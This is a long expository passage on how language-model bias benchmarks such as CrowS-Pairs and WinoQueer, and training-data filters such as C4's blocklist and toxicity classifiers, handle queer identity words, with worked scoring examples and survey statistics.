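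The exclusion matters even though it only removed a word from some averages and didn't remove anyone from a dataset. Smith and colleagues had warned in 2022 that ignoring a group when measuring bias in effect treats it as not worth measuring, which they called "a form of othering and exclusion". Eric Smith, who led that paper, also co-wrote the 2023 one. By that standard, the team should have published a score for "queer", especially since it had apparently already calculated one.

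Hobbs uses the footnote to support a claim about what happens "often", but a single case cannot show that. Hobbs's survey did not count how many papers dropped a word for fitting two categories. Someone could do this by finding every benchmark that sorts identity words under headings, listing the words that plausibly fit more than one, and checking whether each word was filed once, filed twice or left out. This would be easiest for papers that explain their exclusions. It would be harder where a team left "queer" off its list from the start, because the team would have had no reason to mention the omission in a footnote.

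## How bias tests use word lists and opposed pairs

HolisticBias puts one identity word at a time into a sentence. Another common kind of bias benchmark uses contrast pairs, which are two test sentences that differ only in the group named, such as "gay" in one and "straight" in the other. Both start from an identity word list, a fixed list of terms a study uses to represent social groups. But a contrast pair also needs a second word to compare each identity with, and "queer" has no obvious counterpart.

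### How a contrast pair produces a score

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is one of the best-known collections, with 1,508 sentence pairs about American stereotypes. It is designed for masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides.

Take the pair "Gay men are weak" and "Straight men are weak". The testing software hides one of the shared words ("men", "are" or "weak"), records the probability that the model gives to the correct word, and repeats this for the other two. It never hides "gay" or "straight". The score of a sentence is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

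$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid \text{all the other words in } S)$$

where the $u_i$ are the shared words. With invented probabilities, the result might be:

| Hidden word | Sentence with "gay" | Sentence with "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| men | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| are | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| weak | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum of logarithms | −5.12 | −6.03 |

The "gay" sentence has the higher score, so this pair counts towards bias. The benchmark's overall score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence has the higher score. An unbiased model should get 50.

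Nangia and colleagues left the swapped words out of the sum because some are much more common than others. A model might give a sentence about John a higher probability than one about Shaniqua just because the name John appears more often in its training data.

The overall score counts how often the model favours the stereotypical sentence, but not by how much. A model could score 50 because it treats both groups alike, or because it strongly favours the stereotypical sentence in half the pairs and the other sentence in the rest.

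The models behind chatbots usually predict each word only from the words before it, so *WinoQueer* adapted the formula for them. With the adapted formula, words before the identity word have the same probability in both sentences and can't affect the comparison. One of the benchmark's templates is "I don't like <name> because they are <identity>." Only the full stop comes after the identity, so the comparison depends on the probability the model gives the full stop in each sentence.

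### One opposite and one category

For CrowS-Pairs, paid online workers each wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then copied it, changing as little as possible to make it about a "contrasting advantaged group". Each worker also chose one of nine categories for the pair, such as race, gender or sexual orientation, and five other workers checked the result.

These instructions assume that every group has a counterpart. Hobbs found an item that begins "Then they disobeyed god by being lesbians", whose second version replaces "lesbians" with "white". Hobbs thinks this shows that heterosexuality is so ingrained as the default in American culture that people implicitly merge it with whiteness. That is a lot to infer from one sentence, though Nangia and colleagues print a similar example for disability, which replaces "mentally ill people" with "white people". Perhaps some workers wrote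 "white" whenever they couldn't think of a natural opposite.

The item can't measure prejudice against lesbians. The sentence ends with "beginning to kiss", and any model that has learned what the words mean will give that ending a higher probability after "lesbians" than after "white". The benchmark would count that difference as bias.

The workers also had to choose a single category for each pair. Nangia and colleagues knew that some stereotypes, such as that of the angry Black woman, involve more than one. They wrote that intersectional examples were valuable, but that letting workers choose several tags "dramatically lowers the reliability of the tags". The main text gives no figure for the drop. A drop is plausible, since two people can easily agree on the main subject of a sentence and disagree about whether a second tag applies. But the finding concerns how consistently people choose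 tags, and doesn't show that each sentence has only one subject. The scoring formula doesn't use the tags, which only determine which category's average a pair goes into.

Because each pair needed one tag, Nangia and colleagues also removed pairs if the workers who approved them had no majority for one category. They would have removed a pair about butch women, for example, if workers had split evenly over whether it concerned gender or orientation. They kept one pair about Chinese people that three workers labeled as race and two as nationality. They see such disagreement as a sign that the stereotype involves both categories, not as noise. According to the dataset's GitHub page, *CrowS-Pairs*, the published file includes the workers' annotations, so researchers could use the split votes instead of the majority label.

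Only 84 of the pairs are about sexual orientation. The three models that Nangia and colleagues tested scored the stereotyping sentence higher in 55, 57 and 59 of them, or 65% to 70%. The margin of error for 84 pairs is about 10 percentage points, so there is good evidence that all three favoured these stereotyping sentences, but the differences between the models are too small to show which was worst. The paper gives no separate results for lesbians or bisexual people.

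It is doubtful whether the sentences measure stereotypes at all. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined a random sample of 100 pairs and estimated that only 3% had none of the flaws they checked for. These flaws ranged from minor ones, such as spelling mistakes, to fundamental ones, such as comparing a Scottish racehorse with an American one. Even if one ignores basic problems of wording and consistency, only 7% passed.

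Nangia and colleagues reported that 80% of sampled pairs were valid, but they used a more lenient test. Their workers judged whether a pair contained a recognisable stereotype, while Blodgett and colleagues asked whether comparing the two sentences would measure that stereotype. The GitHub page now has a warning that the dataset "may not be a good indicator" of social bias. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025).

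### Why "straight man" distorts scores

Linguists call a group unmarked if people assume it by default and so seldom name it. Heterosexual people are unmarked, so a newspaper might call someone a gay politician but would usually call a straight one just a politician. Hobbs, like Weber and colleagues, cites Blodgett and colleagues for the warning that phrases such as "straight man" are unnatural enough to make test results unreliable.

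Leaving "straight" out of the sum doesn't solve this, because the probabilities of the other words still depend on it. Suppose that in the invented example the probability of "men" after "straight" is only 0.20, since "straight" also appears in phrases such as "straight line", and that the probability of "weak" is 0.03 for straight men and 0.02 for gay men. The "straight" sentence then scores −5.63, still lower than the "gay" sentence's −5.12. The pair counts as bias against gay men even though the model gives "weak" a higher probability for straight men.

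The error can also go the other way. Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, suggest that people mostly use words such as "cisgender" and "heterosexual" in queer-sensitive discussions. In one WinoQueer pair, transgender people, and then cisgender people, are accused of "faking their identity". A model's training data may contain "cisgender" mainly in texts about gender identity, which would make "identity" more likely in the cisgender sentence and hide some of the bias. Since the direction of the error varies, researchers can't correct it by subtracting a constant from the final score.

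Translation software can also mistranslate these words. When Morch and Braun used Google Translate to put WinoQueer into German, it translated "straight" as "gerade", meaning straight like a line, about 10,000 times, and "queer" as "seltsam", meaning strange, about 8,000 times.

Leaving heterosexual people out of a test isn't a good solution either. Hobbs criticises a 2020 study that compared Black people with white people and women with men, but included only homosexual identities for orientation. Without a comparison, a high toxicity score for a sentence about gay men could be due to the rest of the sentence. Comparing "gay men" with just "men" would sound natural and leave the same shared words to score, but it would compare a group with a larger one that contains it.

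### How WinoQueer handles "queer"

To build WinoQueer, Virginia Felkner and colleagues asked 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, including stereotypes about the combination of their gender and sexuality. They combined 182 phrases from the answers with 11 sentence templates, 60 names and three sets of pronouns to produce 45,540 contrast pairs about nine identity groups: LGBTQ, queer, transgender, nonbinary, bisexual, pansexual, lesbian, asexual and gay.

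The paper says that these groups are not mutually exclusive. Respondents could choose several labels, and the percentages for gender add up to 173%, or about 1.7 labels per respondent. But as in HolisticBias, each test sentence names only one identity, so none can fully describe Robin.

WinoQueer also allows more than one opposite. It pairs sexual orientations with both "straight" and "heterosexual", and "transgender" and "nonbinary" with both "cisgender" and "cis". "LGBTQ" and "queer" are paired with all four because they span both gender and sexuality. Costa-jussà and colleagues left "queer" out of their averages because of the same overlap. WinoQueer, one of the papers in Hobbs's survey, is an exception to Hobbs's observation that NLP researchers "often" discard the word.

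Hobbs objects that WinoQueer still assumes queer identities have "corresponding" opposites that exclude them. This is a fair criticism of the word choices, since a trans woman who is attracted to men may call herself both queer and straight. "Bisexual" also contrasts with "lesbian" as well as with "straight", so comparing it only with "straight" can't reveal a prejudice that applies to bisexual women but not to lesbians. But the formula doesn't require the two groups to be separate, because it compares the probabilities of two sentences that could both be true of the same person.

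WinoQueer's overall score depends heavily on the umbrella terms "LGBTQ" and "queer", which account for 44% of its pairs by Morch and Braun's count. Their share is this large partly because each of their sentences appears four times, once for each opposite, instead of twice.

Across 20 models, the average score was 66.5, and every model scored above 50. WinoQueer concludes that models associate these stereotypes with queer people about twice as often as with straight people. That ratio compares the 66.5% of pairs in which the models rated the sentence about queer people as more likely with the 33.5% in which they did not. It doesn't mean that a model would write such sentences about queer people twice as often.

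"Queer" had the lowest average of the nine groups, at 60.0, and "asexual" the highest, at 75.9. Scores varied much more between groups within individual models. One version of BERT, a masked model from Google, scored 91.7 for "transgender" but 27.3 for "pansexual". Its overall score of 64.4 does not show this difference, which is a good reason to keep separate labels, even imperfect ones, in a bias test.

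The team then trained 16 of the models further on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics, and their average fell from 66.5 to 49.5. The individual models still ranged from 36.7 to 70.3, even though the average was close to the ideal score of 50. It is also unclear whether 36.7 is a good score. The paper says nobody has defined what scores below 50 mean, and that some of these stereotypes don't carry the same weight when applied to straight or cisgender people.

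### The Dutch and German versions

In 2026, two teams adapted WinoQueer to other languages. For *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) translated the stereotypes into Dutch and asked 43 LGBTQ+ people whether they recognised them. They kept 145 of the 171 translated stereotypes and added 22 from the survey responses, such as that queer people have blue hair or constantly change pronouns. They also dropped the claims that queer people are "groomers" or "snowflakes", because neither word had a natural Dutch equivalent.

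Morch and Braun translated all of WinoQueer's pairs and also wrote 387 new ones based on 430 experiences that 103 German-speaking queer people reported. The new pairs cover more identities, including agender, genderfluid and demisexual (feeling sexual attraction only after an emotional bond forms). Some also combine an identity with a gender, as in a sentence about asexual women.

| Test | People surveyed | Pairs | Models | Overall score | Score for "queer" | Highest group | Lowest group |
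|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoQueer (English) | 295 | 45,540 | 20 | 66.5 | 60.0 | asexual (75.9) | queer (60.0) |
| Dutch version | 43 | 42,906 | 13 | 50.5 | 40.4 | non-binary (79.0) | gay (37.0) |
| German translation | none | 45,540 | 8 | 49.3 | 51.0 | non-binary (68.7) | LGBTQ (39.6) |
| New German pairs | 103 | 387 | 8 | 56.3 | 66.6 | queer (66.6) | non-binary (35.7) |

The overall scores are weak evidence that Dutch and German models are much less biased than English ones, because the teams tested different models and the Dutch average of 50.5 combines very different results. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, chose the stereotype in 96% of the pairs about non-binary people but only 6% of those about gay people. Beuk and Spanakis warn that a very low score may reflect how common or natural the comparison words are, and they decline to define any score as neutral or fair.

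The umbrella terms "LGBTQ" and "queer" lower the overall score because they make up 48% of the Dutch pairs and have low scores. Weighting all nine identities equally raises that score from 50.5 to 55.6.

The two German tests are easier to compare because they were run on the same eight models. For non-binary people, the average score was 68.7 with the translated sentences and 35.7 with the new ones. For "queer", it rose from 51.0 to 66.6. The new dataset is small, and its results for rare identities are very uncertain (the standard error for "genderfluid" is about 27 points). But the results for non-binary people, the largest group in the new dataset, suggest that the score for an identity depends heavily on which sentences a researcher chooses. In Morch and Braun's tables, "non-binary" scored higher than trans people in the translation, and "queer", "pansexual" and "demisexual" did in the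 new pairs, although they say that bias against trans people was consistently the highest in both datasets.

Both teams treated "queer" as a separate label. In the Dutch survey, 15 of the 43 respondents identified as queer, and 10 of these also chose at least one other identity. Beuk and Spanakis cited this as evidence that people use "queer" as an identity in its own right, so the word needed its own score.

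### How common these designs are

Hobbs's survey covers 55 papers that measured bias related to sexuality:

| Finding | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not clearly define sexuality | 41 | 74.5% |
| Used an identity word list | 40 | 72.7% |
| Went beyond a comparison of straight with LGBTQ+ people | 25 | 45.5% |
| Had no intersectional analysis | 48 | 87.3% |
| Acknowledged that sexuality is a spectrum or hard to quantify | 6 | 10.9% |
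| Considered only homosexuality, or only homosexuality and heterosexuality | 10 | 18.2% |

Hobbs gives the last figure as "10, or 23.6%", but 10 out of 55 is 18.2%. The survey's more detailed results list six papers that considered only homosexuality and heterosexuality and four that considered only homosexuality, so the count of 10 is right. The percentage matches 13 papers, so Hobbs may have added three that also considered bisexuality, but those papers don't match the description.

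Not all of the 25 papers that went beyond a two-way comparison show better practice. Some reported results for several queer identities, but Hobbs also included papers that left out heterosexuality. The six that acknowledged a spectrum did not try to measure anything more complex than identity words.

Some researchers explained why they used only two groups. Hobbs quotes a 2020 paper that compared "straight" with "gay" for simplicity, because its method dealt with pairs of groups. The paper acknowledged that sexuality is a spectrum. A 2019 paper said that using two classes per category allowed a deeper analysis. Both choices were made for convenience, and a researcher with more time could run the same comparison on several pairs of words.

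Research on gender has similar gaps. According to WinoQueer, *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (2022), by Hannah Devinney, Jenny Björklund and Henrik Björklund, reviewed 176 papers and found that most did not explain what they meant by gender. Almost none included non-binary people or considered gender together with other identities, and many confused people's gender with grammatical gender. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) reports that most work on gender bias still compares cisgender women with cisgender men, and that researchers discuss bias against other people separately, as an LGBTQ+ issue.

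Weber and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on queer people and language technology from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. They found that sentence templates were the most common way to look for bias in language models. About 77% of the papers dealt with English, and few took an intersectional approach or involved queer people in the research.

Weber and colleagues say every paper in their survey that specifically studied queerness relied on lists of sexual and gender identities. This seems too strong, unless they meant "specifically" narrowly. About 25 of the 86 papers dealt with pronouns and related wording, and at least one built a chatbot for HIV prevention, which doesn't obviously require such a list.

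The three surveys are not fully independent. Hobbs followed the method of Devinney and colleagues, and both Hobbs and Devinney co-wrote the survey with Weber. Their judgements about what counts as a clear definition or an intersectional analysis may therefore be similar. But the finding that most of these papers use identity word lists is easy to check and probably right.

### Why researchers still use lists and pairs

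Fixed lists and pairs make a test easy to repeat. Other researchers can run the same sentences on a new model and compare the results. After WinoQueer came out, its team found a bug in the evaluation code, reran the tests and published corrected scores. The tests also take little computing time. The team used about 218 hours on graphics processors to evaluate 20 models and fix problems in the code.

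Changing one word also gives researchers more control than ordinary text does. Articles about lesbians differ in many ways from those about straight women, and any of these differences could affect a model's output. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of bias datasets, describes changing one word as a major strength of CrowS-Pairs because it allows fine-grained measurement. Hobbs accepts that identity words leave little room for ambiguity and doesn't want researchers to abandon identity categories completely.

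Templates are especially useful for studying small groups. A speech dataset may have only a handful of non-binary speakers, but a researcher can write as many sentences about non-binary people as about gay men, and nobody has to reveal their identity. However, thousands of sentences from the same 11 templates are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. Beuk and Spanakis published no margins of error and advise readers not to draw strong conclusions from small differences.

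A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to harm. Beuk and Spanakis cite research showing that such scores don't reliably predict bias when people use a model for real tasks. They also asked people how offensive each stereotype was, and found almost no relationship between the answers and how strongly the models favoured it. The largest model in any of these studies of queer stereotypes had 7.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the most capable models have today. The results therefore provide little evidence about the chatbots most people now use.

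Researchers could fix some of the problems without giving up contrast pairs. They could report results for "straight" and "heterosexual" separately, to see how much a score depends on the choice of opposite. They could also put two identities in a sentence and change only one, for example by comparing "queer non-binary people" with "straight non-binary people". This would include people like Robin and work with the existing formula.

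## How filters and toxicity classifiers remove queer text

Developers filter training text by labelling each document, or sometimes each sentence, "keep" or "remove". They don't ask who wrote it, so Robin never has to choose between "trans" and "non-binary". But a filter may remove Robin's blog post about a pleasant weekend, and then the model can't learn from it. Filters seem to remove such posts mostly because queer words often appear near sexual or insulting ones, or because queer words are rare.

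### The steps of a pipeline

Most large training datasets start with Common Crawl, a public archive that a non-profit organisation builds by regularly copying a large part of the web. Developers then discard most of it. Pipelines differ in their details and order, but many include these steps:

| Step | What it removes | How queer text can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Private pages and blocked websites | Queer people often talk in closed groups |
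| Blocklist | Documents with any listed word | The text mentions sex or a reclaimed slur |
| Quality classifier | Text unlike a chosen model of good writing | The text is chatty or full of slang |
| Toxicity classifier | Text that resembles abuse | The classifier associates identity words with insults |
| Deduplication | Copies and near-copies | No obvious reason, unless the text was widely copied |

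Queer text is first lost when sources are selected, before any automated filter is applied. To build *SLAyiNG*, a dataset of English queer slang, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) started from a community list of 792 Reddit forums on queer topics. They excluded forums that were inactive, private or invite-only, or that had adult content, which left 264. Each exclusion was reasonable, but together they removed two thirds of the forums.

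Developers also use blocklists of web addresses. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for phones, calls them common in large datasets. If such a list wrongly classed a queer support site as pornography, it would remove every page on the site from the dataset.

Deduplication compares strings of text regardless of their meaning. It might remove repeated copies of a popular definition of "demisexual", just as it would remove repeated copies of a popular homophobic joke.

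The best-documented pipeline is that of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train a model called T5. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published the dataset at three stages:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens (roughly, words) |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before further cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
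| After every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The filters before the blocklist removed about 64% of the documents. They deleted lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in punctuation, and then pages with fewer than five sentences. If Robin's profile has the line "queer, trans, non-binary" without a full stop, they would delete that line. Nobody knows whether these rules affect queer text more than other text, because Dodge and colleagues examined only what the blocklist removed.

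The blocklist removed 7.6% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining tokens. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. One listed word is enough to remove a document, so a long report on LGBTQ+ health is more likely to be removed than a short one.

### What the C4 audit found

Engineers first compiled the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. It includes "porn", "sex" and slurs against gay and Black people.

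Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns that match identity words, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white". For each, they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal, which can be written as

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{removed, given that the word occurs})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

A PMI of 0 means that the blocklist removes documents containing the word at the average rate. If it removed 30% of documents containing "lesbian", compared with 7.6% of all documents, the ratio would be about 3.9 and the PMI about 1.4. The 30% is invented because the audit gives its results in a chart, without listing removal rates for individual words.

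The words most strongly associated with removal, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". An identity word can have a strong association without being on the blocklist if it often appears in the same documents as listed words. "Lesbian" and "gay" are common search categories on pornography sites, and people who abuse gay men tend to use slurs. Neutral writing can also be removed because "same-sex marriage" contains the listed word "sex", which probably explains why Dodge and colleagues found discussions of marriage law among the removed documents.

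"Heterosexual" is the most revealing of the five words because the filter's reaction to it suggests that the trigger was sex as a topic rather than queerness as such. People mostly write "heterosexual" when discussing sex. Straight people seldom need the word to write about their lives, because heterosexuality is assumed by default. A woman's post about her husband contains no orientation word, whereas a lesbian's post about her wife might well contain one. A rule that treats "heterosexual" and "lesbian" alike can therefore remove much more writing by lesbians.

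Dodge and colleagues also read samples of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", apparently 50 for each word. They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones inoffensive. At that sample size, the margins of error are about 11 and 13 percentage points. So most of these documents were sexual or offensive, and the blocklist was doing roughly what its users wanted. But a substantial minority were harmless, and removing them further reduced the relatively small amount of text about this group.

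The blocklist was less accurate across all topics. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others were hateful, but others covered medicine, law, religion and infant care. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These figures are approximate because software estimated each document's dialect, but the gap is large. It matters for queer text too, since much queer slang comes from Black and Latine communities.

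The audit doesn't show what share of all queer writing C4 lost, because it didn't search for "queer" or compare documents by queer and straight writers. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

### What pipelines do now

Some developers still use word lists. *From Data to Device* describes rules and lists for removing profane German text. Other developers have moved to classifiers. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual open model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages, which the team used to remove the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

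The filter removes 5% of the text in each language, however much abuse that language contains, so more of the text it removes from a language with little abuse would be harmless. One of the five kinds of toxicity in the main training data was bias based on gender and sexuality. This should help the classifiers find homophobia, but they could also learn that any document about gay people is likely to be toxic, unless the training data includes enough harmless ones.

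For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) read 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight kinds of strategy for keeping harmful text out, including trusted sources, word lists, blocked web addresses, toxicity classifiers and human reviewers. They found no mention of a strategy for ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The latest reports they read date from 2024, but Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a trend towards developers disclosing less, so outsiders can't check what most leading developers remove.

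They then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. Software found the names of people in the text and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people built from Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia. Stranisci and Hardmeier divided these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a group that includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed:

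| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
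| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed text mentioning women more often than text mentioning men, although the difference was negligible for Perspective. This is partly because of pornography, as pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed text. C4's word list would probably have a larger effect in a real pipeline, because Stranisci and Hardmeier used it to remove single sentences, whereas C4's builders used it to remove whole documents.

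"Dick" triggered C4's list more often than any other word. Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of those people were presumably called Dick. "Dykes" was among the five most frequent matches for Hatebase, and a word list flags it whether it is an insult, a word lesbians use for themselves, a surname or a set of sea walls.

Which text gets removed also depends on the classifier. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so a harmless post might pass through one pipeline and be removed by another.

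Quality filters removed far more than toxicity filters did. Developers train them to distinguish approved documents from random web pages, then discard text that looks too unlike the approved documents. They were poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those the other filters flagged as harmful.

None of these results shows how filters affect gay, bisexual or trans people. The study didn't record anyone's sexual orientation, and its groups contain only men and women, so non-binary people have no group. It also counts only people notable enough for Wikipedia, so an article about same-sex parents that names nobody would not affect the figures. Stranisci and Hardmeier plan to add mentions of communities, which would make it possible to test how filters treat queer text.

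### Why classifiers flag identity words

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, and identity words often appear in those comments as insults. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues studied comments by Wikipedia editors and found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. A comment with the word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. A classifier can use this real pattern in the data to reduce its errors by treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity, but the pattern fails for people who use the word to describe themselves.

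FastText, a fast and popular kind of classifier, shows how this works. In its simplest form, each word adds a fixed weight, and the score is the average weight plus a constant:

$$\text{score} = b + \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n}$$

Suppose that "queer" has a weight of 6, the other words have weights of 0 and $b$ is −1. "I am queer" then scores 6/3 − 1 = 1, which a sigmoid turns into a 73% probability of toxicity. "I am straight" scores −1, or 27%. "You are queer", sneered at a stranger, also gets 73%, because the word has the same weight whoever is speaking.

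More advanced classifiers process words in combination, so they can distinguish "queer joy" from "disgusting queer". But they give a sentence the same score whoever wrote it, unless their input includes information about the writer.

Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding harmless Wikipedia text containing the identity words until those words no longer predicted toxicity in the training data. They did this without reducing the classifier's overall accuracy, so the error isn't inherent to classification. But someone has to know which words need more examples, and new words keep appearing.

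In a recent study, Veloso and colleagues collected sentences with queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and kept 3,405 that they considered harmless. The fastText classifier used to build Dolma, an open training dataset, flagged 7.8% of these as toxic. HateBERT, a larger classifier designed to catch subtle hate, flagged 31.2%. Both gave their highest toxicity scores to sentences with reclaimed slurs, but they also flagged phrases such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family".

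Those figures cover only harmless sentences, and a classifier that never flagged anything would have no false alarms. Veloso and colleagues therefore also tested four classifiers on 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Classifier | Harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma's fastText | 116 (29%) | 25 (6%) |
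| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 216 (55%) | 48 (12%) |
| Detoxify | 217 (55%) | 53 (13%) |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 316 (80%) | 121 (31%) |

The classifier with the fewest false alarms missed most of the abuse, and the one that caught most of the abuse flagged nearly a third of the harmless sentences. Real text has a less even mix of harmful and harmless sentences than this test. If 5% of sentences with queer slang were harmful, almost nine in ten of the sentences HateBERT flagged would be harmless. A developer could change the score at which a classifier flags a sentence, but reducing one kind of error this way increases the other.

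### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case, because a word that is an insult from a stranger can be a greeting from a friend. Rebecca Dorn and colleagues (2024) tested Detoxify on such words and calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when the classifier misses abuse or flags harmless text. Veloso and colleagues report that the score was 0.59 for text by outsiders and 0.25 for text by members of the group. Part of that gap may arise because people inside the group seldom use these words abusively, and F1 tends to be low when there is little abuse to find.

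In 2026, 19 teams competed to build software that recognises reclaimed slurs. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, gave them 4,983 social media posts, each labelled by five people as using an LGBTQ+ term in a reclaimed way or not. The scores below are the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for the rest. The last column shows roughly what software would get by always answering "not reclaimed":

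| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Agreement between labellers | Best score from text alone | Always "not reclaimed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

An agreement of 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The English labellers' agreement was not far above chance, so it is unclear what a perfect score would mean. Each English post has an official answer, but five other people might easily have given a different one.

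Part of the strong Italian result comes from spelling. "Frocio" is a slur for gay men, and the altered forms "forcio", "forci" and "forcia" appeared 61 times, always in reclaimed posts. "Trans" appeared 456 times and was labelled reclaimed in only five. Software could therefore score well by memorising which label usually goes with each word. "Trans" is also not normally a slur, so "not reclaimed" includes neutral uses as well as abuse, and the scores don't show how often a filter would misclassify reclaimed slurs as hateful.

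For Italian and Spanish, teams could use the author's profile description as well as the post, but doing so lowered the score in 15 of the 24 direct comparisons. Many profiles contained only something like "Music lover" or the name of a city. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, assumed that LGBTQ+ people are more likely to use slurs in a reclaimed way, and trained a model to estimate whether each author was LGBTQ+. Their best scores, 0.86 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish, didn't beat the organisers' simple baseline. Even if the method had worked, it would have protected people's speech by guessing their sexuality, and those guesses could out them.

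Most teams used fairly small models. The best English entry used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that newer ones have since surpassed, so today's best models might do considerably better. But developers filtering trillions of words may not be able to afford them, which is one reason developers still use tools like fastText.

### Rare words and new pronouns

Some queer words pass every filter but are still hard for a language model to handle because they are rare. A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. "She" is so common that it becomes a single token. A new pronoun such as "xem" may remain in pieces, perhaps "x" and "em", and the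 model then has to learn that the pieces together work like "him" or "her".

*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle et al., 2024) found that this splitting contributes to models' mistakes with new pronouns. Giving the pronouns whole tokens and reusing what the model had already learned about "he" and "she" raised accuracy from 14.1% to 58.4%, so the problem is partly fixable. People who use "they" don't have this problem, because "they" is already a single token.

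Filters can also affect the tokenizer. Google's researchers built T5's English vocabulary from C4 after the blocklist had removed every document with the word "sex". Dodge and colleagues note that T5 therefore splits "sex", one of the most common words in English, into "s" and "ex".

Veloso and colleagues measured how well models predict queer slang. They used bits per byte, the amount of information a model would need to reconstruct each byte of a text, so lower is better. They tested models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. Every model did worse on non-binary and drag slang than on other queer slang, and worse on slang from Black and Latine communities than on slang with no specified ethnicity.

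They also looked for the cause in Dolma's filters. A slang term's toxicity score was not significantly related to how badly a model predicted it, but its quality score was. The model was worse at predicting terms that appeared in "low-quality" sentences. They suggest that quality filters may be removing queer slang, which is consistent with Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, where quality filters removed much more text. But informal sentences could be hard to predict and score badly for quality even if no filter had removed anything, so the correlation doesn't show that filtering is the cause. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the quality filter.

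### Shah's argument about clean AI

Shah, whom Hobbs cites for the claim about "dirty data", offers a very different explanation, concluding that "for AI to be clean, queerness will have to be dirty". On Shah's account, technology companies and governments present digital systems as clean, meaning reliable, neutral and incorruptible, even though these systems leak personal data, break down and repeat the prejudices of the people who build them. To keep up this appearance, their makers need something else to look dirty, and queer people have long been a convenient choice.

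One of Shah's examples is the 2022 outbreak of mpox, then called monkeypox. The dating app Grindr warned users in Europe that the disease seemed more common among gay and bisexual men. Shah argues that such targeting makes health authorities study queer men more closely and find more cases among them, which makes mpox look like a gay disease. This feedback is possible, but most known cases that year were among men who have sex with men. Accurate warnings could help these men get vaccinated and save lives, while also adding to the stigma.

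C4 may be the best illustration of Shah's argument, though Shah doesn't discuss it. Its name includes the word "clean", and its builders used a list of "dirty" words to remove documents, including harmless ones about gay and lesbian people. Someone who already thought of homosexuality as mainly about sex might not have noticed anything wrong with removing them.

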